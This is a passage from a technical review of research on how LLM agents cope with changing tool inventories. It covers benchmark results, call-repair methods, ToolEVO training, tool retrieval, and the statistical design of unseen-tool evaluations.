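| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% | 6.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% | 4.32 |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% | 3.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% | 4.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% | 3.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +0.9% | 3.20 |

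GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same on the original servers, but after five rounds Opus was more than half a point ahead. A score on unchanged tools is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle an update. Judging by the variances Liu and colleagues report over five evaluations, GPT-5.4's decline is about five times its standard error. Opus's decline is less than twice its standard error, so Opus may not have declined.

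Llama's and Qwen3.5-9B's scores barely changed because both models were already failing most of the tasks. That explanation fits Gemma less well, since Gemma's initial score was close to that of GPT-4o, which fell by 15.5%.

Wrong tool choices did not rise significantly in the three strongest models. Planning errors, such as skipping a necessary step, and reasoning errors, such as misreading a result, each rose by about a third. The paper reports increases of 34.1% and 35.6%, but it is unclear which is which because the introduction and results assign them differently.

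Two such errors occurred in attempts to book train journeys in China. In one, an update had added optional minimum and maximum prices to the ticket tool. GPT-5.4 called the right tool but set both prices to zero, found no trains, and scored 4 instead of 10. In the other, the new description of a parameter mentioned another tool that could supply station codes. The agent looked up codes and searched between only two stations, whereas the original call had covered every station in both cities. Its score fell from 10 to 5.

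These results suggest that the strongest models choose tools from their current descriptions fairly well, but have more trouble adjusting their arguments and plans. However, the judge gives each attempt only one error label, for the earliest mistake that led it astray. It also counts a missing preparatory step as a planning error, even if the agent failed to identify a tool that it now needed. Some selection failures may therefore be labeled as planning errors.

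### Which changes hurt, and why removal looks harmless

Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by an estimated 0.96 points, followed by integration at 0.90 and a new tool description at 0.81. Removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13 points, while replacing a tool and pruning parameters raised them slightly. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the changes to suit each server, not at random. When several changes affected one task, Liu and colleagues divided the score difference equally among them, so these figures are rough.

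The removal result applies only when another tool takes over the removed tool's essential functions. The benchmark has no case like the remote servers that stopped responding altogether. Losing a tool that has no substitute is a harder problem, and in the sandbox study of altered tools, the trained models made up answers when this happened.

The choice of tasks may exaggerate the decline. DeepSeek-Chat wrote the tasks for the original servers, and Liu and colleagues kept only those that agents could solve there, so any change to the servers could lower the scores even if the tools became no harder to use. In a check with 50 real servers and 86 tasks, scores on historical versions were 12.3% lower than on current ones for GPT-5.4, 11.7% lower for Sonnet and 4.1% lower for Opus. That supports the ranking of the models, but this check moved agents from current servers to older ones, which may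 have lacked something the tasks needed, although Opus's small loss shows that most of the work remained possible.

The judge is a language model, but its rankings of attempts agreed fairly well with those of three human experts (average correlations between 0.73 and 0.85). Opus 4.6 might also have an advantage because an earlier Opus model wrote the changes. Its small loss on the real historical versions and the large decline of Sonnet, a related model, both count against this.

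Other limits affect how far the results apply to deployed agents. Each task comes with a fixed list of servers, so no agent has to find an updated tool in a large inventory. Liu and colleagues also left out servers that require an access key, and those servers tend to update more often. They tested finished models without controlling how developers had trained them, so the benchmark can't show whether varied training made Opus more stable.

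GPT-5.4 scored 6.71 after five rounds with a memory module and 6.24 without one. Modules for reflection and planning helped slightly less. Liu and colleagues report these scores only for the changed servers, so the modules might have helped just as much with the original ones.

### Repairing a call without retraining

A developer can also catch some errors after the model has written a call. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) study interface drift, in which the text around a tool changes without changing what the tool does. They rename parameters, leave outdated examples in descriptions, and add distractor tools with similar descriptions.

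SchemaShield-Lite checks each call against the current interface. Suppose a ticket company renames `date` to `departure_date` but forgets to update an example in the description, and the agent copies the old field name from it. The system detects that `departure_date` is missing and sends the model the request, the current definition, the faulty call and a list of the call's errors. The model gets one chance to correct the call. If the call names no tool, the model first has to choose one from the list of tools.

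This raised the small Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy after drift from 71.7% to 81.3% on 300 tasks from DICE-Bench, a benchmark of conversations among several people, and from 58.0% to 80.5% on 200 tasks from BFCL. In separate runs, simply trying again reached only 72.7% and 61.0%, so most of the gain seems to come from the specific error messages. About a third of the repairs on DICE-Bench corrected mistakes the model had also made before the drift. The extra calls increased token use by 33% on DICE-Bench and 47% on BFCL.

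The benefit of repair depends on the model. Llama 4 Scout often failed to name any tool, and repair raised its accuracy on BFCL only from 63.5% to 66.5%. Drift had reduced GPT-4o mini's accuracy only from 86.5% to 84.0%, so there was little to repair.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied each change separately on DICE-Bench to find out which one caused the drop. Adding a distractor tool lowered the score by 4.7 points, outdated descriptions by 1.3, and renamed parameters by 0.7. The last two drops amount to about four tasks and two tasks out of 300. *MCPEvol-Bench* also found that additions hurt most, but the DICE-Bench comparison favours that result because every task originally offered only one tool, so the model didn't have to choose between tools until the distractor was added.

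A check of this kind can catch only calls that break the interface's rules. Nearly all of the model's new failures on tasks it had solved before the drift involved such calls. GPT-5.4's search for trains that cost nothing would probably have passed the check, because both prices were valid numbers.

### Changes that produce no error

Some updates leave every call working and change only what it returns. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied such changes, along with more obvious ones, in Python, Node.js and SQLite. After one Python update, for example, a program prints "3" where it used to print "Priority.HIGH". The researchers listed possible repairs for each affected program, and 41% of the wrong ones passed a test on typical inputs. Adding one unusual input, based on the release notes, reduced that to 6.5%. The study concerns code repair rather than tool choice,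 but an agent that checks a new tool with one ordinary trial call could miss a change in the same way.

Outdated knowledge can also be stored outside the model. Many agents keep a library of skills, which are written procedures for jobs such as deploying a service, and which mention particular tools and settings. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that identifies which of a skill's assumptions about outside services matter and checks whether they still hold. A language model repaired a skill in one round 10% of the time when told only that the skill was out of date, and 78% of the time when told which assumption had failed. Retraining the model on new tools would not by itself correct an old procedure in its library.

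### Training with outdated descriptions

An earlier project, ToolEVO, trained models to cope with changed tools. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, kept the old descriptions in the prompt while the server ran new versions with different names, parameters or response formats. The model could discover the change only by calling the tool and reading the error message. If a tool had been removed, the error message included a recommended replacement.

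To collect examples, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching sequences of actions and returns more often to promising ones. At each point, the search takes the action *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)),

where *Q* is the average reward after that action, *P* is the probability the model gives it, *N* counts visits to this point, *N*(*a*) counts tries of the action, and *c* sets how much to explore. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has visited a point 16 times. A familiar call with *Q* = 0.2 and *P* = 0.7, tried 13 times, gets 0.2 + 0.7 × 4/14, or 0.4. An alternative with *Q* = 0 and *P* = 0.3, tried only once, gets 0.6, so the search tries the alternative next.

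The model also analyses errors during the search. Once a new tool works, the model writes an updated description into its prompt. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the successful attempts. For comparison, they trained a second version on examples collected with the same search from a server whose tools matched the prompt. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, first for easy questions and then for hard ones.

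| Model and training | Tools match the prompt | Changes used in ToolEVO's training | New changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no further training | 35.5 / 14.9 | 31.5 / 9.8 | 10.7 / 8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, fixed tools | 70.2 / 29.5 | 37.2 / 13.0 | 20.4 / 9.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, ToolEVO | 66.7 / 30.3 | 66.2 / 28.9 | 61.6 / 28.3 |
| Qwen2 7B, no further training | 48.2 / 14.8 | 41.5 / 13.5 | 42.4 / 11.1 |
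| Qwen2 7B, fixed tools | 68.8 / 30.8 | 40.8 / 17.3 | 47.8 / 16.9 |
| Qwen2 7B, ToolEVO | 70.7 / 31.5 | 68.7 / 32.1 | 65.3 / 27.7 |

Training on fixed tools nearly doubled Llama's accuracy on easy questions when the prompt was correct, but most of that gain disappeared when the tools changed. Llama trained with ToolEVO kept nearly all of its gain, even when the tools changed in ways it hadn't seen in training. Both versions learned from the same kind of search on the same benchmark, so this is closer to a direct comparison of training on fixed and changing tools than the studies of varied training are.

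However, this evaluation tests a different skill from dynamic selection. The tool descriptions in the prompt are wrong, so a model that trusts them does badly. ToolEVO trains the model to trust error messages over its prompt, and the new changes produce the same kinds of error as those in training. When Chen and colleagues removed reflection on faulty calls, Llama's accuracy with new changes fell from 61.6% to 41.7% on easy questions, so practice in recovering from errors accounts for much of the benefit. The RL model in the sandbox study also recovered well when the error message included the replacement's name, although its training tools never changed.

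Stronger models needed this training less, even in 2024. With only the outdated prompt and the error messages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.2% on easy questions when the tools matched and 60.2% with the new changes.

### Finding tools in a large inventory

A search program often selects which tools the model sees, so it also needs to keep up with changes to the inventory. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, found that several load some tool definitions only when the model searches for them. Claude Code initially loads only a core subset of its 43 tools, and Codex ranks tools by matching keywords.

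*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) compared several ways of giving a Qwen agent access to tools, using ten tasks. With every tool definition in the prompt, the agent completed nine tasks with 200 tools but none with 2,000, because the definitions no longer fit in the prompt. With "code mode", in which the model writes scripts that call tools, it completed nine tasks with either number of tools. A separate retriever found 65% of the necessary tools among 200 and 44% among 2,000. Using that retriever with 2,000 tools, the agent completed four tasks, or nine when it could fall back on code mode with the full catalogue.

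Developers sometimes add past requests to a tool's entry in the search index, which can put new tools at a disadvantage. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* (2026) found that on one benchmark, when the right tool had a history of use, adding requests put it among the first five results 14 percentage points more often. Tools without a history became harder to find. They were still harder to find when the added requests belonged to the wrong tools, so any text that looks like a request seems to draw searches towards the older tools.

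Renaming can cause a similar problem. *TabAgent* (2026) describes a small classifier that shortlists tools from a catalogue it has trained on. For this classifier, a tool's name mattered mainly as a key to the tool's record of past use. New names had almost no effect if the record was kept, but precision fell from 0.793 to 0.364 when a synonym replaced the name and the record was lost. Removing half of the tools that a task didn't need raised precision to 0.846.

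The index may also be out of date. The system in *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) refreshes its index every 15 minutes, so it can briefly offer a tool's old definition. It also has no way to detect when it rarely finds a tool because of a poor description.

A selector trained on a fixed set can still work with later additions if the system tests them first. *RouteAlign* (2026), which selects among language models instead of tools, fitted its selection rule to seven models and then left the rule unchanged while adding others, each tested first on reference tasks. Average performance rose from 60.4% to 68.6%. Part of the rise came from adding a stronger model, GPT-5, but the unchanged rule was able to make use of it. A similar system for tools would need to make trial calls to each new tool before putting it into service.

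### What recent frontier models add

Frontier models now score well on large, fixed inventories of tools. CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* collects developers' own results on MCP Atlas, a benchmark with 36 real servers. It lists 83.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, though the two companies used different test software. According to *GPT-5.4's Tool Search Is Solving a Real Problem* (2026), OpenAI found that tool search cut GPT-5.4's token use by 47% on 250 MCP Atlas tasks with no loss of accuracy.

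*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives some reason to expect better adaptation. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well and how efficiently a model learns unfamiliar environments, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. An agent that learns quickly by trial and error should also recover more easily when a tool changes. But the announcement doesn't compare Astra's performance before and after its tools change, and *MCPEvol-Bench* showed that models with equal scores on unchanged servers can respond very differently to updates.

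Commercial models have probably trained on far more tools than the agents in the controlled experiments. If so, the results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that training on very many tools helps a model pick a suitable one from its current description, but doesn't ensure that it will use an updated tool correctly. GPT-5.4 had no trouble finding the ticket search, but it set a maximum price of zero. Practice with successive versions of the same tool might do more to prevent that error than practice with another thousand tools.

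## What an unseen-tool split can and cannot show

Studies of how agents handle new tools usually use an unseen-tool split. Researchers withhold some tools from training and test the agent on tasks that need them, often alongside tasks that need only the training tools. Similar scores, such as 75% on tasks that need the withheld tools and 78% on the others, do not necessarily show that the agent can adapt to a changing set of tools.

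That conclusion assumes the withheld tools were new to the model in a way that matters and that the agent had to choose them. It also assumes that the score reflects the training rather than easy tasks or luck, and that success with one new list predicts success with a list that keeps changing. A study can violate these assumptions in at least nine ways.

| Fault | Control |
|---|---|
| The withheld tools have new names but familiar functions | Withhold whole function classes too, and report them separately |
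| The model knows the tools from pretraining | Test the same model before training, and include invented tools |
| The candidate list gives the answer away | Add similar tools, unfamiliar wrong tools and lists with no right tool |
| The score covers only the final answer | Record and score each choice of tool |
| The unseen tasks are easier or harder than the seen ones | Run an untrained reference model on both |
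| The list changes only once | Repeat the same tasks after each of several changes |
| Live services or the judge vary | Freeze the tools, check results by program, and compare the judge with people |
| The test has few tasks or one training run | Calculate the sampling error in advance and repeat the training |
| No version of the agent trained with varied tools | Train one on matched data |

### How new were the tools?

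Two tools can have different names and do nearly the same job. When He and colleagues tested unseen requests with unseen tools, training had included a weaker version of the right tool, paired with a different request. A good score on this test shows that the model can move from one tool to a similar one, but not that it can handle a new kind of tool.

AppWorld's split has a related weakness. A task goes in the unseen half if it involves even one Amazon or Gmail tool, so the agent may do much of the work with familiar tools. In one Gmail task, the agent must replace a résumé attached to a draft email with a photograph. It needs file-system tools, which are familiar, to find the photograph.

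Researchers can report how similar each test tool is to the training tools. He et al. count a training tool as related to a test tool if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.5, and plot accuracy against the number of related training examples. This plot is more informative than an average over all "unseen" tools, although similar wording doesn't guarantee a similar function.

The withheld tools may also have leaked into the training data. Chakraborty and colleagues checked for this in StableToolBench with a simple classifier that links words in a request to tool labels. They trained it on requests from the ToolBench pool, after removing exact and near copies of the test requests. It still chose the right tool for 81.7% of the test requests, 23 percentage points more than the best system that chose tools with a language model. It also beat those systems on the groups of supposedly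 unseen tools.

A classifier of this kind can predict only tools that appeared as labels in its training data. It should therefore score zero on tools absent from that data, and it does on the stricter split that Chakraborty and colleagues built. Any research team could run this check with little effort before training an agent. Few teams seem to exclude the overlap. Of sixteen published methods that learn from ToolBench data, two are described as excluding the test requests and two as excluding the held-out tools.

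Even the stricter split can't remove what a model knows from pretraining, so it is still essential to measure the model's score before the training under study. If a model solves 70% of the unseen tasks before that training and 72% after it, the training taught it little about new tools.

### Did the agent have to choose?

If a candidate list contains only the tools a task needs, the agent has little to choose. If each list has one unfamiliar tool and that tool is always right, an agent that simply prefers unfamiliar names would score 100%. Some unfamiliar tools therefore have to be wrong, some tasks should have no suitable tool, and the order of the list should vary.

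Filling the list with similar tools makes the test harder, but then more than one tool may be right for a request. Two annotators checked the labels of 50 requests in Chakraborty and colleagues' held-out set. One labelled tool could not do the job, and 23 labels were incomplete because the tool covered only part of the request or another tool served at least as well. Dropping those 24 requests hardly changed the main result. But if the 259 unchecked requests have the same rate of problems, about 124 more labels are faulty. A test of selection should accept every tool that does the job, or include only requests that one tool can serve.

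The final score can also hide where a system failed. In one test, Chakraborty and colleagues had a retriever pick five tools by their descriptions and a language model choose among them. The right tool was among the five for 68.9% of held-out requests, and the model chose it for 53.4%. When they added stored requests about other tools to the search index, these figures fell to 33.3% and 27.8%. The final score almost halved, but when the right tool was among the five, the model chose it 77% of the time before the change and 83% after. The remaining cases may have been easier, but nearly all of the loss came from the retriever. To separate the two stages, the researchers also reran the model with the right tool added to the list whenever the retriever had missed it.

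Scores for final answers are even harder to interpret, because the training tools stayed available in most of the AutoTool experiments. The conference version of the paper includes one test without them. Given only the 886 new tools, AutoTool with Qwen3-8B scored 66.7% on AIME24 and 43.8% on HotpotQA. Zou and colleagues report that both scores are less than 2% below those with the full set. This test is better evidence than the other results because the agent could not have succeeded by using its old tools.

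The comparison is still weak evidence of good selection, because many of the new search tools may work equally well for a HotpotQA question. It also leaves out Qwen3-8B before training, which may already have been able to use the new tools. Zou and colleagues measure how often the agent selects the right tool and find that this hit rate rises with final accuracy, but they report an overall rate rather than one for new tools. A clearer test would use tasks that only one new tool can solve, and would score the first relevant call separately from the answer.

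Researchers can also measure what influences a choice. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) does this with two versions of each question, one of which begins with an irrelevant cue, such as the first line of a Python script. The effect of the cue is

ΔTool = (rate of tool calls with the cue) − (rate of tool calls without it).

If the agent runs Python on 30% of questions without the cue and 70% of questions with it, the cue's effect is 40 percentage points. On questions that don't need Python, a positive effect indicates a learned shortcut. The same calculation can measure the effect of changing a tool's name.

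### Unequal halves

As with GPT4Tools and ToolLLM, the seen and unseen tasks may differ in difficulty. Scores from a model trained on neither set help to estimate that difference. Fang and colleagues tested four such models alongside the ones they trained for ToolCompass. The table gives scores in per cent and the change in points from seen to unseen tasks, calculated before rounding.

| Model | AppWorld, seen | AppWorld, unseen | Change | FTRL, seen | FTRL, unseen | Change |
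|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.2 | 63.1 | −7.2 | 33.1 | 54.3 | +21.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.8 | 58.5 | −12.3 | 44.2 | 49.6 | +5.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.3 | 54.9 | −3.4 | 40.6 | 43.9 | +3.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.2 | 55.6 | −14.6 | 35.5 | 52.2 | +16.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained with GRPO | 58.3 | 56.8 | −1.5 | 34.8 | 60.4 | +25.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained with ToolCompass | 70.6 | 64.8 | −5.9 | 47.0 | 64.0 | +17.0 |

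On AppWorld, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score 7.2 and 12.3 points lower on the unseen tasks than on the seen ones, although Fang and colleagues trained them on neither half. The unseen tasks are therefore probably harder. The model trained with GRPO drops only 1.5 points, and that small drop needs an explanation other than almost perfect transfer.

Subtracting the average drop of the four untrained models, 9.4 points, doesn't properly correct for the difference in difficulty between seen and unseen tasks. It would imply that not having practised with Amazon and Gmail raised the GRPO model's score by 7.9 points. Evidently the difference in difficulty isn't the same number of points for every model. GLM-5.2 is a closer match, because it has the same score as the GRPO model on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, the GRPO model is 1.9 points ahead of it, or 8 tasks out of 417. That is a respectable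 result for a small model, but far from proof that GRPO taught it to handle new applications.

FTRL has the opposite bias. Of the 28 models in Fang and colleagues' main comparison, 26 score higher on the unseen half. The two exceptions are the 9B models trained with StepTool and MatchTIR, which both reward individual calls. The agent trained with GRPO scores 25.6 points higher on the unseen half, but GPT-5.5, which had none of this training, scores 21.3 points higher. This suggests that most of GRPO's difference comes from the questions rather than from better use of unseen tools.

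Other companies' models are an imperfect reference because they may have learned about only some of the applications. Qwen3.5-4B before training would be better, because it shares the trained model's strengths and weaknesses. Another control is to train two models, one on each half, and test both on everything. Each task is seen to one model and unseen to the other, so averaging the results cancels out the difference in difficulty.

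### A small gap and a high score

The generalisation gap and the score on unseen tools measure different things. On AppWorld, the 4B model trained with ToolCompass has a wider gap than the GRPO model, at 5.9 points against 1.5, but it solves more of the unseen tasks. A company about to add new applications would choose the ToolCompass model, because its users care how many tasks the model solves with those applications.

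Training can improve performance on both seen and unseen tasks and still widen the gap between them, if it helps more on the seen ones. ToolCompass widens the gap, but about 64% of its gain over GRPO on seen tasks carries over to unseen ones. MatchTIR also widens the gap, but it makes the agent worse with new applications. The share of the gain that carries over is therefore a more useful measure of a training method than the gap, provided that the comparison starts from the same model.

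The size of the gap also depends on how researchers score success. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, each with several variants, and has a stricter score that counts a scenario only if the agent completes every variant. Fang and colleagues report this stricter score for ToolCompass and two other training methods, LOOP and SEAL. The table gives percentages for Qwen3.5-4B, with drops in percentage points.

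| Method | Tasks, seen | Tasks, unseen | Drop | Scenarios, seen | Scenarios, unseen | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | 65.9 | 59.0 | 6.9 | 39.9 | 24.2 | 15.7 |
| SEAL | 67.3 | 59.2 | 8.0 | 41.1 | 26.4 | 14.7 |
| ToolCompass | 70.6 | 64.8 | 5.9 | 48.2 | 29.5 | 18.7 |

ToolCompass has the smallest drop from seen to unseen applications when Fang and colleagues count tasks, and the largest when they count scenarios. It scores highest on unseen applications by both measures. A small drop is useful for predicting performance on new tools from a test on old ones, but it is a poor basis for ranking agents.

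### One new list, or a series of changes

Adding tools to a list doesn't change the names, descriptions or functions of the tools already there. An agent that relies on remembered names may miss a better new tool, but its old choices still work. Testing an agent after the list has grown once therefore can't show whether it would call a tool that had been removed or use a changed tool in the old way. Zou and colleagues describe expanding AutoTool's list over several rounds, but their main results use the full list of 1,346 tools, so those results don't show how performance changed as the list grew.

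In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4's score for effective planning fell from 5.71 to 5.52 after three rounds of changes, and to 3.87 after five. A test that stopped after three rounds would have missed most of the decline.

A series of tests is most informative when the researchers report every stage in order and retest the agent with the original tools. If the score doesn't return to its original level, something other than the tools has changed, such as an outside service or the agent's stored memory.

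### Unstable services, judges and small samples

A live ticket service may fail between one agent's test and another's. Liu and colleagues packaged their servers so that later tests can use the same versions, and Lv and colleagues used a sandbox. Such tests don't measure how agents cope with outages unless the researchers deliberately add the same outages for every agent.

A scoring error that affects all agents equally matters less than one that favours a particular kind of agent. For example, a judge that gives long solutions lower scores may penalise an agent for trying a new tool before relying on it. AppWorld mostly avoids this problem because a program checks the results. When a study needs a language model as a judge, people should check a sample of its decisions on each agent, without knowing which agent produced the solution.

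An agent's behaviour can vary between runs even when the tools are frozen. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense task and 0.10 on another, although the software started in the same state. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that across 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points from one run to another.

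The choice of test tasks adds more uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from all the tasks that the researchers might have used. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, each either passed or failed, the standard error is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The GRPO model's scores on AppWorld correspond to 98 of 168 seen tasks and 237 of 417 unseen ones. Their standard errors are 3.8 and 2.4 points, so the 1.5-point drop from seen to unseen tasks has a standard error of √(3.8² + 2.4²), or 4.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 10 points to a rise of about 7. We can't tell from these tasks alone whether the model does worse on unseen tasks.

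FTRL's unseen half has only 32 questions, so at a score of 60% the formula gives a standard error of 8.7 points. Miller notes that the formula tends to overstate the error when answers can earn partial credit, as they can in FTRL, but ToolCompass's lead of 3.6 points over GRPO is still small by comparison. Fang and colleagues also used FTRL's test questions to choose the training settings for that benchmark, following an earlier study's procedure. They did this for every method, which makes the comparison fairer, but the scores still come from questions that influenced the training choices. For AppWorld, they used a separate development set.

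### A test that could settle the question

None of these controls shows whether a fixed toolset teaches selection as well as a varied one does. To test that, researchers would need to train one version of the same agent on each kind of toolset. Both versions would start from the same model and learn from the same requests, with the same functions behind the tools, the same number of examples and the same amount of computation.

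In the fixed arm, the function that returns fares would always have the name `search_tickets`, the same description and the same candidate list. In the varied arm, its name, description and candidate list would change, and the name `search_tickets` would sometimes belong to another function. The lists would be about the same length in both arms, because longer lists in the varied arm would give its model extra practice at choosing. A third arm could keep names and descriptions fixed but vary which tools appear together. It would show whether a failure in the fixed arm comes from training on the same tools or on the same list.

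The researchers would then test every arm, and the original model, in seven conditions: the unchanged inventory, new tools, and the five changes that distinguish choosing a tool by its name from choosing it by its description. Each task must require an altered tool, because tasks that don't would dilute the effect.

Training for the varied arm shouldn't include the exact kind of change used to test it. If it includes swapped descriptions, a good score after another swap may reflect that training. The researchers could train several versions of the varied arm, each without one kind of change, and test each version on the change it missed. This takes a lot of compute, but it distinguishes a general habit of reading descriptions from a set of separately learned responses.

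Lv and colleagues compared PAFT with clean demonstrations, which is close to this design, but PAFT's altered examples also teach the model to refuse and to recover from errors.

The starting point for measuring a loss also matters. Lv and colleagues report that after 200 training steps, PAFT's accuracy with a forbidden familiar name was 28.6% above the baseline for unchanged tools. A misleading name is unlikely to make the task easier, so the baseline is probably the score of the model trained on clean examples rather than PAFT's own. In a matched test, each arm's loss should be measured from its own score on the unchanged inventory.

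### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose each arm attempts 400 tasks in each condition, with these results:

| Condition | Fixed arm | Varied arm | Fixed arm's loss | Varied arm's loss | Difference in losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged inventory | 80% | 80% | – | – | – |
| New tools | 74% | 76% | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| Descriptions and functions swapped | 35% | 68% | 45 points | 12 points | 33 points |

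The fixed and varied arms differ greatly on the swap but look almost the same on the unseen-tool split, where both lose a few points. The split alone could therefore suggest that varied training isn't worth the trouble. One explanation is that the fixed arm has learned no use for a new tool and has to rely on its description, while a familiar name still triggers the old choice.

The standard error of each score follows from Miller's formula. With 400 tasks, it is 2.0 points for a score of 80%, 2.4 for 35% and 2.3 for 68%. If the four sets of results behind the 33-point difference are independent, its standard error is

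√(2.0² + 2.4² + 2.0² + 2.3²) = 4.4 points.

The 95% interval is 33 ± 1.96 × 4.4, or about 24 to 42 points, so chance in the choice of tasks is very unlikely to explain the result. For new tools, the difference in losses is 2 points with a standard error of 4.2. The 95% interval is about −6 to 10 points, which is compatible with a modest advantage for either arm.

Using the same 400 requests in every condition would make the test more precise, because some requests are hard for both arms. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference between scores A and B as

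SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* · SE_A · SE_B),

where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of results. Applying the same idea to all four scores, a correlation of 0.5 between each pair would reduce the standard error of the 33-point difference from 4.4 to 3.1 points.

Repeated use of the same tools increases the standard error. Suppose the 400 tasks are 100 groups of four, with one tool per group. An agent that misunderstands a tool will probably fail several of its tasks, so the results contain less information than 400 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the variance is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large, and the standard error rises from 4.4 to 6.9 points. The large difference would still be statistically significant after this correction. In one of Miller's real examples, a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was about three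 times the uncorrected one.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, estimates how many items a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference between two scores. Extending its usual approximation to four independent scores gives about 55 tasks per condition to detect the 33-point difference and about 13,600 to detect the 2-point one. A few hundred well-chosen tasks are therefore enough to detect a heavy reliance on names, but detecting small differences on new tools requires a very large test.

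Testing on more tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from training. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2018 study by Reimers and Gurevych, who compared single scores from two identical systems. Up to 26% of the comparisons showed an apparently significant difference. Each result was correct for the two runs compared, but it couldn't show that one method was better than another.

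*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends repeated runs and calculates how many each agent needs. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number is approximately

runs per agent = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect. With the paper's typical σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Those runs repeat the test with the same agent. When Fang and colleagues trained the 9B ToolCompass model three times, its AppWorld score on unseen tasks had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. At that level of variation, a 2-point difference would take about 14 training runs per arm.

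The 33-point difference needs far fewer, but a single training run per arm would still be unwise because scores after a swap may vary more between runs than ordinary scores do, as in the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues.

Making more comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. With six changed conditions and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, if the tests are independent. *evalci* offers Holm's correction, which orders the results by p-value. The smallest of the six p-values has to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

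### Showing that two arms are equally good

To show that fixed training is as good as varied training, researchers can't rely on failing to find a difference. They would have to decide beforehand how large a difference matters, say 5 points, and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. In the invented results for new tools, the interval from −6 to 10 includes zero and extends beyond 5 points in both directions, so the test shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

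*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that combines equivalence limits, fixed in advance, with a null test and a positive control. The null test compares two samples from the same model. If it finds a difference, the measurement is faulty. The positive control is a condition with a known effect that the method has to detect.

In a test of tool selection, the null test could compare the fixed arm with itself. The positive control could be a simple program that always chooses tools by remembered name, which should do well on the unchanged inventory and fail after a swap. If it still does well after the swap, either the tasks don't need the swapped tools or the tool list reveals the answer in some other way.

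Even a well-run test would settle the question only for the model and range of tools it used. A larger model might choose tools by their descriptions after either kind of training. Its scores before training would help explain such a result, because they would show whether training on a fixed set of tools had taught the ability or only preserved it.

### What the split is still good for

An unseen-tool split is still a useful first test. It quickly identifies systems that cannot use a new tool without retraining, such as ToolkenGPT, which scored zero on unseen tools. It can also show that a training method does harm. MatchTIR's lower score on new applications is informative because Fang and colleagues compared it with GRPO on the same tasks, so the difficulty of the unseen half affects both methods.

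An unseen-tool split is close to the right test for a company that adds tools but never removes, renames or changes old ones, because the company mainly needs to know how well its agent uses the additions. It would get a good estimate by withholding recently added tools from training, then testing the agent on real requests with the full list of candidate tools. It would need a different test before reusing an old tool name for a new function.
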